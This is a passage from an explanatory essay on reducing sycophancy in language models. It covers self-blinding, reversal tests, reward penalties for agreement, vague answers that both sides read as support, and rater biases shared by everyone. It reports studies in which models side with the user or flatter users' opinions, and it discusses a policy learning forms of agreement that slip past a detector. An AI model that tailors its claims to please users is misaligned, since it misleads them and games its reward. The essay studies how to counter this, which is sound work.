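Language models can write successfully for a divided audience when everyone judges the same text. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had a model write 1,614 notes on X and compared their ratings with those of human-written notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's notes scored about 0.10 higher among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes.

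SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes, has gone further and trained a version of Grok on this kind of feedback, using data about what people had previously found helpful (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). The company's automated writer uses this model alongside a standard one and wrote 52% of the notes that X showed as helpful in June 2026. It also filters its drafts and deletes notes that get poor early ratings, so training explains only part of its success.

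This is probably the largest example of a model optimized for approval from people who disagree. But a note is a single public text about a factual claim, so the example doesn't show how the method would work for private advice, where each user asks something different.

### Keeping the user's opinion out of sight

A model can't tailor its answer to a user's opinion if its input doesn't reveal that opinion. Given only "Does rent control work?", for example, it can't give supporters and opponents different answers. Developers could have another model reword prompts neutrally, and could leave out stored user profiles, which tend to increase inappropriate agreement.

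Telling a model to ignore an opinion it has already seen works much less well. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 60 disputes about things like an overhanging tree or a roommate's dirty dishes. They gave the model both people's full accounts and asked it to pick a side. They changed only which account belonged to the user, and averaged the results over the order of the accounts.

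Calling a person "me" instead of "them" raised the log-odds that GPT-4.1 would side with that person by 9.34 on average, enough to turn a 1% chance into 99%. The increase was 16.10 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Asking GPT-4.1 to ignore which person was the user, or to imagine not knowing, reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person, by 5.94 in log-odds.

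Christian and Mazor then tried self-blinding, in which a fresh copy of the model answers without the biasing information. The copy judged a dispute between, for example, "Person D" and "Person Q", and the original model saw the verdict before answering the user. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict 79% of the time, and its bias became much smaller. But it followed verdicts in the user's favour more often than those against (83% compared with 76%), so some bias remained.

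In these disputes, the models rarely called a blinded copy without being told to, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. A developer could avoid both problems by having ordinary software prepare the blinded prompt and send the copy's answer directly to the user. Both models are fairly old, so newer ones might use self-blinding better.

Self-blinding corrects a finished model, but developers could remove the advantage of tailoring during training, where it arises, by hiding the user's opinion from the reward model. The policy would receive the whole prompt, but the reward model would receive a neutral version, so it would give an answer in favour of rent control the same score whoever had asked. The policy would then gain nothing by tailoring its answer to the user. Christian and Mazor didn't test this method, but its effect follows from how a reward model works.

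Hiding the opinion also makes the diversity of the rating pool useful again, because opposing preferences cancel out when the reward model has no information about who holds them. The pool still has to be balanced. In the earlier reward-model example, if 90% of the raters were supporters, the reward model would learn to score the answer in favour about 1.1 points higher for everybody.

Other parts of a conversation can reveal the hidden opinion. An answer that begins "You're right that rent control works" shows what the user thinks, and the reward model might learn to value such openings. Clues can also remain in the prompt. In a related experiment on race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated a person's gender when it asked its blinded copy for a decision, but up to a third of its requests contained gendered pronouns. Loaded terms and assumptions about rent control are harder to remove than pronouns,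 and a careless rewrite could delete facts the user needs the model to consider.

### Reversing the user's opinion

Christian and Mazor's disputes are also an example of a reversal test, in which researchers give the model the same question with the user on the other side and check whether the substance of the answer changes. The test suits contested questions particularly well because researchers don't need to know the correct answer, only that the answer shouldn't depend on who is asking.

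*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reports a similar test in which a user says they really like or really dislike a poem. The model's comments were compared with those it wrote when the user gave no opinion. Starling-LM, an open model, commented more positively on 70% of the poems when the user liked them and on about 7% when the user disliked them. If it had judged only the poems, the two percentages would have been similar.

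Developers could use the test in training by having the policy answer both a supporter and an opponent of rent control, then subtracting κ points from the average reward for each unit of distance between the two answers' positions. If fully one-sided answers sit at +1 and −1, the reward is 7.5 − 2κ for a tailored pair and 7 for a balanced pair. Any κ above 0.25 removes the advantage of tailoring in this example.

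A simpler method is to train the model on answers that don't depend on the user's opinion. Papadatos and Freedman report that Jerry Wei and colleagues did this with four versions of the language model Flan-PaLM, using questions about language research. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on such questions but didn't fall on questions about politics or philosophy. Developers therefore can't assume that a model trained to be consistent on one subject will be consistent on others.

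Preference data needs a similar balance between users who are right and users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest counting the correct and mistaken user claims in a dataset and reweighting them before training. In the earlier example of unbiased raters and users who were mostly right, the agreeing answer won 69% of comparisons. If the developer gives correct and mistaken claims equal total weight, that share falls to 50%, so agreement alone no longer predicts what raters prefer.

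Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model could tell everyone that rent control works, or praise every poem it reads, and still pass the reversal test. An average can also hide unfairness in individual cases. GPT-4.1 usually sided with the user in the disputes, but in a minority it favoured the other person. If the two biases had been equally common, the average would have been zero even though many users got a biased verdict.

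Someone also has to decide whether two answers differ in substance. Papadatos and Freedman had GPT-4 judge which of two comments on a poem was more positive. In a small check, its verdict changed 17.5% of the time when they swapped the order of the comments, so they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Spotting a political slant in a long answer is probably harder.

### Deducting points for agreement

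Developers can also leave the ratings alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty, λ, whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA

A is again 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

where β, m₁ and m₀ have the same meaning as in the formula for the change in agreement rate. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ). This makes it equal to m₀, so training no longer favours agreement. If m₁ is already smaller, no penalty is needed.

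Suppose agreeing with a user's false belief adds 1.5 points to the reward. With β at 1, the ratio m₁ / m₀ is e^1.5, so λ is 1.5 and the penalty exactly cancels the bonus. The formula also works when average rewards are misleading. In the earlier example with a few exceptionally charming answers, the required penalty is 0 with β at 0.1 and about 0.58 with β at 1.

Shapira's team proves that, of all policies that don't increase agreement, the corrected one is the closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would produce. The model can still learn to prefer clear answers to muddled ones, for instance. But the correction only holds agreement at its starting level, so it would do little for a model that already sided with users most of the time before preference training, as several open models did.

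Shapira and colleagues define the penalty for agreement with false beliefs, so applying it to rent control would require deciding when agreement is unwarranted. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt is also impractical. They propose a single penalty instead, chosen so that agreement doesn't rise on average, but this could be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. They haven't tested either version.

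Papadatos and Freedman tested a rougher penalty of this kind. They trained a probe, a small classifier that scores how sycophantic an answer is from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted a multiple of its score from the reward. They then used best-of-N selection, with N up to 32, to choose comments on 300 poems. Choosing from more comments made the selected ones more sycophantic under the original reward from UltraRM, a model trained on both human and AI preferences, but less sycophantic under the corrected reward.

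They also tested Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences. Selecting comments by its original reward already reduced sycophancy, and adding the penalty reduced it further. The lack of human ratings may have helped, or the model may have been too small to learn a preference for agreement. Developers should therefore measure a reward model's bias before correcting it.

The penalty works only if the agreement detector that supplies A is accurate. When Papadatos and Freedman trained their probe only on questions of opinion, it learned to penalize all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They added examples in which the user was sometimes right, so that the probe would learn to distinguish sycophancy from correct agreement. In their examples about poems, the answers labelled as not sycophantic were always neutral, so the probe may partly have learned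 to favor a neutral tone over an honest opinion.

Selecting the best of 32 answers also optimizes much less strongly against a detector than reinforcement learning does. A policy trained against the detector for thousands of steps might learn forms of agreement that the detector misses, such as emphasizing the user's best arguments and leaving out the rest. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle and leave the trade-off between less sycophancy and general performance for later work.

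### Answers that both sides read as support

If a user asks whether rent control works, a model could reply that "protecting communities means taking housing costs seriously and getting the policy right". Supporters may take this as an endorsement and opponents as a warning. If both groups read it that way, m in the rating formula is +1 for everyone, even though they all see the same text. Suppose the vague answer has a quality of 6, the same as the one-sided answer.

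| Answer | Supporter's rating | Opponent's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Written for supporters | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Vague | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Cross-rating catches the answer written for supporters but rewards the vague one. Bridging would do the same, because approval from both camps raises i_n. The vague answer would also pass the reversal test and probably escape an agreement penalty. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality can be hard to distinguish from soft endorsement.

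Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy to include implicit agreement through hedging and leaving out relevant concerns. Their grading model has separate categories for neutral answers, omissions and implicit validation. An automated check like this could deduct points from evasive answers, although telling these categories apart takes fine judgment.

Raters could also summarize an answer's claims before scoring it. If supporters of rent control summarize an answer as favoring the policy and opponents summarize the same answer as opposing it, the answer is ambiguous, even if both groups like it. Readers of a balanced answer should report roughly the same claims, such as that rent control helps existing tenants but can discourage new building.

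Community Notes has some protection against vague notes because each note must address a particular post, and raters can mark it as poorly sourced or as missing the key point. A writer can't easily be vague about whether a photograph shows last week's flood. A model has much more room to be vague when it answers questions about politics or personal decisions.

### Faults that every rater shares

Cross-rating removes only the part of the bias that differs between raters. Suppose every rater adds one point for confident prose, whatever they think of rent control. A confident answer of quality 6.5 then averages 7.5 in any pool and beats a cautious answer of quality 7. The same applies to long answers, impressive but broken links, and misconceptions that nearly everyone holds. Hiding or reversing the user's opinion doesn't help either, because these preferences don't depend on it.

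Ratings alone can't show whether a popular answer is good or merely has a style that everyone likes. The raters in Li and Bakker's experiment more often described the AI-written notes as neutral and well sourced. They may have been right, or polished writing may have made the sources look more convincing than they were.

Outside checks can help settle this. Wojcik and colleagues measured whether notes changed readers' beliefs as well as whether readers found them helpful. Miller and colleagues cite research that found 97% of COVID-19 vaccine notes were entirely accurate. This suggests that bridging can select for more than a pleasing style, at least when notes have to cite evidence and raters can look it up. Chatbot developers could have experts check the facts in a sample of highly rated answers.

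### When users should get different answers

Some tailoring makes answers better. A landlord and a tenant who ask what to do about a new rent law need different advice. Someone planning a religious funeral wants suggestions that suit the religion, even if atheists would find them less appealing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that a model should respect genuine preferences and, where appropriate, acknowledge users' experiences. Their grading scheme puts claims based on faith or moral values in a separate category instead of treating them as factual errors.

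The methods above can discourage such help. Suppose the funeral advice has a quality of 8 for the person who asked but 5 for someone with different beliefs. In a pool split evenly between the two groups, it would average 6.5, so a generic answer that everyone rates 7 would score higher under cross-rating. Every user would then get a worse answer than they could have had. The person who asked is the best judge of whether advice suits their life. An assistant that remembers their faith, budget or health can also spare them from explaining it every time.

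A single answer for everyone isn't necessarily neutral. It may reflect the values of the largest group of raters, or of the people who built the model. Hiding information can also be unfair, and Christian and Mazor accept that knowing certain facts about a person sometimes leads to a fairer decision.

Developers could try to adapt answers to users' goals and circumstances while keeping claims about the world the same. The tenant and the landlord can get different advice about what to do next, but they should get the same account of how rent control affects housing supply. A reversal test would keep the user's situation and values fixed and change only what the user believes about rent control. If the account of the evidence also changes, the model is tailoring it to what the user wants to hear.

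The ratings could follow the same division. Users would judge whether an answer was useful to them, and people with opposing views would judge whether its factual claims were accurate and fairly presented. Opponents of rent control would not rate how well advice to a tenant suits the tenant, but they could mark it down for leaving out inconvenient evidence.

The two parts are sometimes hard to separate. Whether rent control is good policy depends on its effects, but also on how much someone cares about current tenants compared with people still looking for a home. A model could explain which conclusion follows from each priority and let users apply their own. It could also start with the priority a user has already expressed, which would be more convenient for them, but if it stopped there, a tenant and a landlord would each read only the half of the argument they already agreed with.
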